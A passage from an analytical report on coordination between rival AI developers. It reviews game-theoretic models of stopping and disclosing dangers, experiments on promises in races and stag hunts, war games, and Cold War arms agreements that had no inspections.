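where λ is the hazard rate and λ′ is how fast it is rising. In the market-share example this expression can never exceed κ, which is 0.4, while progress raises profits at a rate of 0.8. There is then no ceiling, and even perfect monitoring doesn't guarantee that the firms stop. This version may suit AI better if models that already exist could still escape or be misused after training ends. The original result holds up better if each active firm adds to the danger but the danger still ends when they all stop. The ceiling is then wherever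 it would be if only one firm were creating risk.

The model also assumes that news of a stop is conclusive. But a firm might keep training in secret, and one that could fake a stop would be tempted to. If A faked a stop, B would stop when it heard the news, and A would keep training until it heard that B had stopped, gaining the advantage of stopping second. This might do only limited harm past the ceiling, where the cheat also wants to stop once its rival has, but before the ceiling the cheat would keep going. If B knew that A could fake a stop, it would also respond more slowly to a real one, which would have much the same effect as a longer lag.

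Finally, both firms in the model know the hazard rate and agree on it. Suppose instead, in the market-share example, that B thinks the danger is half as great as A does. If A stops at its own ceiling of 3.5, B sees this at once but carries on to about 4.4. If A is right about the danger, the chance of disaster rises from 78 to 91 per cent. Perfect monitoring doesn't help, because the firms still disagree about the risk.

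In the model, neither firm has anything to learn about the danger, but a real B might take A's stop as a sign that A had found something alarming. Choi and colleagues found that a firm uncertain about the danger may also delay deploying its AI so that it can learn from its rival's experience instead of taking the risk itself. B could not easily tell whether A had stopped out of alarm or was waiting for B to go first.

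## Models of telling a rival about a danger

A firm that stopped because it found something alarming could tell its rival, but whether the rival should believe it depends on what backs the claim. Besides cheap talk and verifiable evidence, the firm could use a *costly signal*, an action that a sender with something to hide would find too expensive to imitate. A laboratory head who calls AI dangerous is engaging in cheap talk, one who cancels a profitable product over the danger is sending a costly signal, and one who gives rivals a test they can rerun is providing verifiable evidence.

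### When words are enough

Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant who would be bored in an easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in a hard one if it is low. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If the hard job paid so well that she wanted it whatever her ability, the employer would learn nothing from what she said.

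Between these extremes, a speaker who wants to exaggerate only a little can be believed if the message is vague. Suppose the risk from AI could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely, and A would always like B to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. B can't trust a precise figure from A, but A can credibly report whether the risk is above or below 30 per cent. If the risk is exactly 30 per cent, A wants B to believe 40. B would expect 15 after hearing "below" and 65 after hearing "above", which are equally far from 40, so A has no preference between them. A prefers "below" at any lower risk and "above" at any higher risk. No message would be credible if A wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, as a developer would if it wanted its rival to slow down as much as possible.

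A speaker may also want to break a promise, or want a false one to be believed. Farrell and Rabin call a promise *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is neither. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a stag hunt it is self-committing but not self-signalling.

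In Aumann's example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8, because she has the rabbits to herself. A hunter who has already decided on rabbits would still promise to hunt stag, since she gets 8 instead of 7 if her partner believes her. A developer planning to race would promise restraint for the same reason. Aumann concluded that the promise conveys no information, so it doesn't make the listener any surer of her partner, and she needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure before hunting stag.

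Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talking would still help a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order matters. If the speaker decides what to do only after speaking, and expects the listener to believe her, she does better by keeping her word. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Charness found that people playing such games for money usually believed these promises and kept them. But a developer with a secret training run under way is like the hunter who has already decided to hunt rabbits, so its promise is least credible in the very case its rival worries about.

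Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found a less obvious way for talk to work. In their model, each of two governments privately knows how inclined it is to arm. A few governments would arm whatever their rival did. Fear of those few leads the most nervous of the rest to arm, fear of both groups leads slightly calmer governments to arm, and so on. Under some conditions, this makes an arms race certain, however rare the truly aggressive governments are.

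Now suppose each government first calls itself a hawk or a dove, with no penalty for lying. An aggressive government says "dove", hoping that the other side will stay unarmed. A relaxed government, which would arm only if it were almost sure that the other side would, also says "dove". A nervous government mainly wants to match what the other side does, so it says "hawk". This makes the other side more likely to arm, but the nervous government then knows what to expect. Because nervous governments say "hawk", those that say "dove" are mostly relaxed and can risk trusting each other. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

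In an AI race, the aggressive players would be developers that want to build regardless of what their rivals do, including any that consider the danger small. Such developers are probably not rare enough for this result to apply, since people in the industry disagree widely about the danger. Baliga and Sjöström also stress that talk is useless when both sides are known to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

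### Reassurance at a price

A state that can't convince its rival with words might convince it by taking a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He used the idea to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

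*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, as in a stag hunt. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Either kind loses 1 if it cooperates and the other side doesn't, and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α. Each state knows its own kind and thinks the other is benign with probability *t*.

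With a single round, a benign state would cooperate only if *t* were above one half. With two rounds, it can use the first to show that it is benign. But a hostile state will also cooperate in the first round if α is too small, giving up a little so that it can exploit its rival later, and even a benign state won't risk cooperating if α is too large. When *t* is below one half, first-round cooperation proves that a state is benign if α is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

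| Chance the other state is benign | First-round stakes that make cooperation conclusive, as a share of second-round stakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20–25% |
| 20% | 40–67% |
| 30% | 60–150% |

A suitable level of stakes exists however little the two sides trust each other, but the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow when trust is low. A real government would have to find that range without knowing its rival's payoffs. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, medium stakes did work best, but benign players cooperated much less often than the model predicts.

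AI makes the stakes harder to get right, because the last round may matter far more than anything before it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that it could not do so by making an up-front sacrifice that doesn't depend on its later conduct. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack until its AI is ready, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice. In Kydd's model, this corresponds to an α that is too small. If each side thinks the other has a 20 per cent chance of being benign, the first round has to put at least 40 per cent of the final stakes at risk, and it is hard to think of any concession that large short of stopping the AI programme.

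Breaking a public pledge, by contrast, damages the state's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would deter a state so powerful that it no longer needed anyone's good opinion. Leaders and their aims also change, so even a sincere pledge may not last. They see more promise in having the state put up something that it gets back only if it behaves well, such as assets in escrow. But the assets would have to be worth more than the advantage, and some form of monitoring would be needed to establish whether the state had broken its word. They are more hopeful if rivals already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, since a modest signal might then be enough.

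### When silence gives a developer away

If a developer can prove what it says, its motives matter less, and its rivals can also learn from what it chooses not to prove. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and each wants its rivals to think it is careful. Suppose also that proving a score is free. Rivals would at first assume that a silent developer had an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would publish its score. Rivals would then assume that silence meant 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the very worst had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*. Rivals would learn about each other's safety practice without any agreement or inspectors, provided that they trusted the scores.

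Small obstacles can stop the process. If publishing hurts a laboratory as much as losing 10 points in its rivals' estimate, those scoring below 20 stay silent. If publishing does no harm but one laboratory in ten has no score and can't prove it, those scoring below 24 stay silent too, and rivals can't tell the two groups apart. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat both obstacles as forms of a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. They fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and found that this cost was high on average and varied a lot. If AI companies are similar, a rival's silence about safety is fairly weak evidence that it has something to hide.

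For proof of a danger, the cost includes the hint it gives rivals about how far the laboratory has got.

### Warnings that reveal a lead

Ding builds a model around this hint, prompted by Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased AI model Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Laboratory A privately knows whether its tests have produced proof of a danger and whether it is *advanced*, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but its rival, B, could still catch up. Ding uses *q* for the probability that a laboratory with proof of a danger is advanced. Advanced laboratories find dangers more often, so proof of a danger is also evidence that A is advanced.

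A chooses whether to publish the proof. A warning is worth *b* to A, which includes the benefit of letting others fix the problem and any reward for reporting it. The warning costs *k* to prepare, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*. If B speeds up in response, A loses *K*_H if it is advanced and the smaller amount *K*_L if it is not. So if B speeds up after a warning with probability *x*, A's payoff from warning is

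*b* − *k* − *K*_H*x*

if it is advanced, with *K*_L in place of *K*_H if it is not. A publishes when this is positive.

B then chooses between its planned pace and a faster one. Speeding up is worth *v*_H to B if A is advanced and the smaller amount *v*_L if not. It costs *c*, plus a further *h* if the danger is real, because B could suffer from an accident as well. After a warning, B therefore gains by speeding up if the probability it gives to A's being advanced is above

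*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*_L) / (*v*_H − *v*_L).

If speeding up is worth 10 when A is advanced and 0 otherwise, with *c* = 3 and *h* = 1, then *u* = 0.4. Ding assumes that B would keep its planned pace if it heard nothing.

Warnings provoke B only if *q* > *u*. In that case the hint that A is advanced outweighs the proof that racing is dangerous, and B speeds up after a warning with probability *b*/*b*†, or with certainty if *b* is larger than *b*†, where

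*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*).

Take *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K*_H = 2, *K*_L = 1, *b* = 1.4 and *C* = 4. Then *b*† is 2.8, and B speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory publishes if its cost is below 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which happens for 10 per cent of its findings. Other laboratories publish if the cost is below 0.9, or for 22.5 per cent of their findings. Since 60 per cent of findings come from advanced laboratories, the probability that a published warning comes from one is

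(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.225) = 0.4.

This is exactly the belief at which B is indifferent between its two options.

B can't do better by speeding up after every warning. No advanced laboratory would then publish, because it would lose 2 to gain 1.4, and warnings would come only from laboratories that B had no reason to chase. If B never sped up, advanced and other laboratories would both publish 35 per cent of their findings. B would then be 60 per cent sure that a warning came from an advanced laboratory, and would want to speed up. If a law required laboratories to publish every finding, B would likewise want to speed up and would do so after every warning, whereas it does so after only half of voluntary warnings.

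It is hard to say how often real laboratories behave like B. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This supports the idea that news of a rival's progress speeds laboratories up, but the rumours didn't include proof of a danger.

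### Rewards and private channels

Since laboratories in the model withhold most of their findings, a government might pay them to report more. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how much a warning reduces the risk. Suppose in the example that a warning lets others cut the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, and that B raises it by 4 points if it speeds up. A would lose 25 units in an accident, so the cut is worth 0.5 units to A, and any subsidy adds to that. The last column of the table averages over all dangerous findings, including those that A keeps to itself.

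| Subsidy | Findings published | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 18% | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 25% | −0.075 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 50% | 0 |
| 1.3 | 19% | 64% | +0.11 |

A small subsidy helps slightly, but at a subsidy of 0.9, which gives the *b* of 1.4 used above, warnings do as much harm as good. The subsidy draws in more advanced laboratories, and B speeds up more often in response, which discourages just enough of them to keep B's belief at 40 per cent. An official who judged the subsidy by the quality of the published warnings, or by how advanced their senders were, would see no change and miss the extra racing. Ding finds that if rivals' private costs of speeding up differ, the belief rises a little with the subsidy, but the extra racing remains.

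Without a subsidy, warnings lower the risk on average for any parameter values in the model. If A's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only if it expects the repairs to reduce the danger by more than B's acceleration increases it. Everyone shares the risk of the accident, so a warning that makes A safer makes everyone safer. This doesn't hold if A also warns for the publicity, or if a warning protects A's own customers while B's acceleration endangers other people.

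With little or no subsidy, there is a second equilibrium, in which nobody warns B. Each laboratory stays silent because B would assume that any warning came from an advanced laboratory and would speed up in response. Ding considers this equilibrium implausible because a laboratory that isn't advanced has the most to gain from giving a warning, and B should realise this.

A confidential channel does better than a subsidy alone. It would let A report privately to the people who can fix the problem, without B finding out. A private report reaches fewer of them, so it is worth 1.2 to A, compared with 1.4 for a public warning. An advanced laboratory therefore gives up 0.2 by reporting privately, but avoids a loss of 2 if B would have sped up. It is indifferent between the two options when B speeds up after 10 per cent of public warnings. If B sped up more often than that, every advanced laboratory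 would report privately, and B would have no reason to speed up after a public warning.

In equilibrium, B speeds up after 10 per cent of public warnings, down from 50 per cent. Advanced laboratories now report 30 per cent of their findings, with slightly more than half of those reports made privately. Other laboratories report 32.5 per cent, all publicly. With the subsidy still at 0.9, reporting now cuts accident risk by an average of about 0.46 percentage points, whereas before it had no average effect. B's belief after a public warning is still 40 per cent. The improvement depends on the private channel not leaking, and leaks may be difficult to prevent if companies that use the channel also work with B.

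### A rival that changes its mind

In Ding's model, a proven danger lowers B's payoff from speeding up by a fixed amount, *h*, which B knows in advance. The warning therefore can't convince B that it had underestimated AI's dangers in general, though that may be an alarmed developer's main reason for giving one. Raising *h* indicates how much this could matter. If *h* were 2 instead of 1, *u* would rise to 0.5, and B would speed up after 35 per cent of warnings instead of 50. If *h* were 3, *u* would equal *q*, and B would speed up after none. Evidence that B could reproduce on its own models might raise *h* in this way, because B could no longer dismiss the danger as a flaw in A's work.

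B also can't slow down in the model, since its only choices are its planned pace and a faster one. The model therefore shows how a warning can backfire, but not whether one could lead to restraint. If a warning raised B's estimate of the risk enough to put it in a stag hunt, B would still need assurance that A would hold back too, and news that A was advanced could undermine that assurance. But Ding notes that learning of A's lead would discourage B from racing if the lead were too large to overcome.

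In Ding's model, A and B meet only once, and only A has anything to disclose. Laboratories that expected to exchange warnings for years could stop warning a rival that rushed ahead after each one, and the rival would lose by this because it needs to hear about shared dangers too. In a long race, the leak that deters A from warning B could even help them keep an agreement, because hidden leads make a slower pace harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If both had findings, they could exchange them simultaneously, and each would learn about the other's progress while revealing its own. Neither Ding nor Fudenberg and Koh model such an exchange, and the results on capability suggest that it could go badly if the two discovered that they were almost level.

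## Experiments with people in races and coordination games

The models so far assume that each developer works out its best choice and expects its rivals to do the same. People playing for real money often do neither. Experiments can test whether people hold back when nobody forces them to, and whether exchanging promises or seeing what the other side has done makes them more likely to.

### A race with every move in view

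*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against a rival who chose Unsafe, they earned 2 and 0.6. Races lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

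However, a winner who had chosen Unsafe could end up earning nothing from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 per cent group who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of earning nothing. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but players who lost did not.

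Suppose each player had to choose once for the whole race. The table gives a player's average payoff in points, followed by how sure the player would need to be that the rival would choose Safe. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Assurance needed | Unsafe choices |
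|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | no amount is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 3% | 56% |

On these payoffs the 60 and 90 per cent groups both faced a stag hunt, but at 90 per cent Safe was the better choice if there was even a slight chance that the rival would choose it too. People chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions that the higher risk would make players more careful and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often.

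In the real game players could change course every round, which makes it harder for both to keep choosing Safe. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step, at little risk. This is the small-scale cheating that Polborn's model allows. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that if players can copy each other's last move, the equilibrium at 90 per cent is to start with Safe and then copy, while at 60 per cent both players choose Unsafe in almost every round. So in theory the two groups should still behave very differently.

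In unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.61), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 per cent. The statistical model in their registered plan gives a smaller coefficient of 0.28, which narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). That model lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, so part of the larger coefficient may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

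The paper's title also claims more than its data can support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Falling behind therefore seems to have tempted careful players, but it is less clear that it affected anyone else.

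After every round, players saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk. This is close to perfect monitoring with a one-round lag, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But no group played without this information, so the experiment can't show whether it made players more or less careful. Either is possible if people copy what they see their rivals do.

The experiment also didn't test verification, because the players couldn't talk and so had no promises to check. A player's Unsafe choices could make a rival lose the race, but only the player who made them risked a disaster. In most models of an AI race, the main reason to hold back is the risk of a disaster for both sides.

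### Promises between strangers

People who can talk first do much better, at least in a stag hunt. *Communication in coordination games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested a game in which a player who hunted hare got 800 whatever the other did, and a player who hunted stag got 1,000 if the other did too and nothing otherwise. Hunting stag was the better choice only for someone more than 80 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag. In some versions, one or both players could first announce a choice, which was not binding. According to figures that Charness gives for the second half of the experiment, players never both hunted stag without announcements, but did so 53 per cent of the time when one player could make an announcement and 90 per cent of the time when both could.

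In another type of game that Cooper and his co-authors tried, however, two-way messages did not always reduce failures to coordinate, even though one-way messages helped.

Promises were also unusually easy to believe in their stag hunt. A player who meant to hunt hare got 800 whatever the other did, and so gained nothing by misleading them. Clark and colleagues (1997) tested a game more like Aumann's, in which a player hunting hare got 900 if the other hunted stag and 700 if not. Players announced stag 81 per cent of the time but hunted it only 42 per cent of the time. Without messages, they hunted it 19 per cent of the time. When both had announced stag, they followed through half the time, compared with 96 per cent when Clark and colleagues repeated the earlier game. Promises were therefore much less useful when players had a motive to mislead, but they still increased cooperation.

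Charness got far better results from games of the same kind. He had 252 people, nearly all of them students in Barcelona, play for ten rounds with changing partners. In the sessions with messages, one player in each pair marked a slip of paper to say which option they intended to choose. Both players then hunted stag 86 per cent of the time, compared with between 13 and 21 per cent in sessions without messages. It made little difference whether the payoffs required a player to be 67 or 88 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag before it was worth doing the same. Without messages, trust declined, and the share of players hunting stag fell from 55–60 per cent in the first two rounds to 35–40 per cent in the last two.

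It is unclear why Charness's players were so much more trusting than Clark's. Clark used two-way messages and Charness one-way, and a handwritten slip may feel more like a promise than a message on a screen. To check whether people felt bound by what they had written, Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma. Players promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent of those who promised did so. Receivers cooperated after only 10 per cent of such promises.

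Farrell was right that the timing of a message matters. When Charness made senders choose their move before writing the message, behaviour became unpredictable and was not dramatically different from play without messages. A developer's promise should therefore be more credible if it comes before the developer has paid for the next training run.

### Words or a track record

Developers can also judge each other by past conduct, which is a form of monitoring. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared this with messages about intentions. The players, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, met a new partner in every round. In some sessions, one member of each pair sent a message about what they intended to do. In others, one member saw what their partner had done in the previous round, against somebody else. The table shows how often players cooperated.

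| Game | No information | Message | Partner's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Words worked better than a track record in the stag hunt, where a player had no reason to lie, but worse in chicken. Duffy and Feltovich had expected a track record to work better in the prisoner's dilemma too, because a promise to cooperate there isn't credible, but on this measure the two worked equally well.

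Promises helped much more in Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma than in Charness's, perhaps because players had less to gain from cheating. Cheating a cooperative partner raised a player's payoff from 70 to 80 in Duffy and Feltovich's game and from 90 to 120 in Charness's. If that difference is the reason, promises might be enough to sustain an agreement that leaves little to gain from cheating, even when it isn't strictly self-enforcing.

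A track record is still weaker than verification. In the experiment, players saw what a partner had done to someone else one round earlier, when the stakes were the same. If the stakes are rising, a laboratory's record of careful releases gives rivals weaker evidence of what it will do next.

### When people know where the danger begins

The most encouraging evidence for unverified agreements comes from an experiment about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Members first proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips, both non-binding. They then bought their chips without seeing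 what the others were buying, so they couldn't check anyone's pledge until after they had bought their own.

Some groups knew the threshold exactly, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether groups knew the size of the loss.

| What the group knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss | Members who bought fewer than they pledged |
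|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 2% |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 82% |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 75% |

When the threshold was known, members who broke a pledge also hurt themselves. If the other nine bought 15 chips each, the tenth member could spend €6 on the last 15 and save €15. The game was a stag hunt for ten players, and groups nearly always reached the good equilibrium. The two failures each happened because one member bought far fewer chips than promised.

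When the threshold was uncertain, the incentive to keep a pledge disappeared. Once a group had 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each member on top of the usual 5 cents. A chip that cost €1 was therefore worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the person buying it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. These groups promised more than the others, proposing about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than half of them.

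In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had known the threshold were also more trusting, because they could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. Much of this trust came from agreement about the danger, so trying to build trust between rivals might achieve little if they remain unsure where the danger begins.

Groups could tolerate a little uncertainty. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted and found that collective action succeeds when uncertainty is below a certain level and fails when it is above it. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, that level would be a range of about 16 chips, compared with the actual range of 100. At 16, each chip would cut the chance of disaster by enough to be worth its €1 price to the buyer alone.

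AI developers are probably on the wrong side of such a line, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its makers are likely to lose control of it. Their disagreement about how bad the disaster would be may matter less, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, where even the smallest possible loss, €10, was worth paying €6 to avoid. Agreeing on a red line would make cheating easier to recognise, but it wouldn't recreate the incentive in the successful groups, where crossing the threshold was certain to bring disaster. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds might recreate it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites initial evidence that warnings of an approaching threshold could improve cooperation, and notes that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation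 than no threshold.

Everyone in these groups agreed on the odds. Suppose that nine members correctly believe the threshold is 150 chips, while the tenth sincerely believes it is 130. The nine buy 15 chips each. The tenth thinks 135 chips are already enough and buys none, and all ten lose €15. Inspectors would have found nobody acting in bad faith. If the nine had known what the tenth believed, they could have saved the group without changing the tenth's mind, by buying 17 chips each, and still come out ahead. Developers don't have this remedy, because a developer that has already stopped can't cut back further to make up for a rival that continues.

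### War games

No published experiment or war game seems to have varied how well rival AI developers can check on each other. The closest work, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about possible AI futures. Facilitators who had run it over four years reported that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These structured recollections don't compare games with and without verification, so they can't show how much verification contributed.

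*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Inspecting a rival's data centres would not by itself have changed the belief that shaped their advice.

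Some researchers now use AI models as players instead of people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises, and conflict sped up when both sides' statements were highly credible. This suggests that believable signals don't always calm a rivalry. The result may not apply to agreements between AI developers, though, because a nuclear crisis differs from an AI race and a credible threat differs from a credible promise to stop.

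It is also doubtful that models can stand in for people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and some changed their choices when the same game was presented in a different format. Two models with the same overall rate of Unsafe play could react differently to a rival.

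A better test would need only modest changes to that race. Players could exchange promises beforehand and share the risk of a disaster. Some pairs would then see each other's moves immediately, some after a delay and some not at all. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns. A version with delays of several lengths could also test Fudenberg and Koh's result that a modest improvement in monitoring can be worse than no improvement.

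### From students to laboratories

Students playing for a few euros are in a very different position from the head of an AI company, and the small stakes may not be the biggest difference. Experimenters give players a table of payoffs and tell them that everyone has the same one. Developers have to guess their own payoffs as well as their rivals', and much of their difficulty is not knowing whether they are in a stag hunt at all. Charness's players could keep their promises in one game and break them in another because they knew which game they were playing.

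Other differences make agreement easier for the developers. Most of these players were anonymous and met each partner once, while laboratory heads have known each other for years, can talk at length and may have to deal with each other again. But unlike the students, they may be replaced before they have to keep a promise.

For these reasons, we can probably learn little about laboratories from the percentages. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful, since similar people under similar rules behaved very differently when the incentives or the information changed. They are good evidence that unenforced promises can be worth something, but weaker evidence that such promises would be safe to rely on. When Barrett and Dannenberg's groups knew the threshold, 18 out of 20 avoided disaster, which is impressive for strangers who couldn't check on each other. But only two of the 200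 members fell far short of their pledges, and that was enough to cause disaster in the other two groups.

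## Arms agreements that had no inspections

Governments have relied on unenforced promises even when they had a lot to lose. Between 1958 and 2002, the United States and the Soviet Union (Russia after 1991) made five agreements or sets of matching pledges on nuclear or biological weapons that included no inspections of their own. Each side could check some of these promises fairly well by satellite, but outsiders had almost no way to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

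### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and public alarm about fallout grew. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower (1958) replied in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity" and had reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with its planned series.

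American officials wanted to know what they could detect and what they stood to lose. In 1958, a government working group on halting nuclear tests sent the White House a report, now declassified, on both questions. One appendix, by the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe, covered hiding and detecting underground tests. Another, by the CIA, covered how a moratorium would affect Soviet weapons.

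*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American records to trace what followed. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The next day, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same.

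Nobody ever built the control posts, so each side had to rely on its own instruments. All three countries squeezed in tests before negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. The United States detected them and held back anyway. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the country free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. Even with so little left of the original promise, none of the three tested for another 20 months. (American scientists did carry out tiny "hydronuclear" experiments, far too small for anyone abroad to detect, which their government did not count as tests.)

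Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. His generals had been pressing him to test, just as the Pentagon had pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy. Kennedy resumed underground testing within weeks. In late October the Soviet Union exploded two bombs that American officials estimated at about 30 and 50 megatons. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring. In March 1962 Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

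However, the inspections that the two sides had been arguing about would probably not have saved this agreement. The United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to check whether they were earthquakes or secret explosions. But the Soviet Union prepared in secret and then tested openly, and visits to those sites would not have revealed the preparations. The United States fell several months behind in atmospheric testing because it had not prepared to the same extent.

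The negotiations over a permanent test ban stalled over inspection visits. American negotiators first asked for 20 a year and Kennedy was willing to go as low as five, but the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system because he thought it would still discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one with no gaps. The Americans were also working from new data that exaggerated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake.

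In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left underground tests out of their nuclear test ban because they couldn't agree how to check for them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty covers the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each country could detect the others' tests from outside their territory. It has no inspections, and the three original parties have kept to it. It also made underground testing routine, so both superpowers went on developing new warheads.

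### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no procedure for checking that they comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 because it had decided that they added little to its nuclear arsenal.

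Neither side could see much evidence of what the other was making, because a plant that makes vaccines or animal feed has much the same equipment as one that makes anthrax, and a satellite can photograph only the roof. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme under cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

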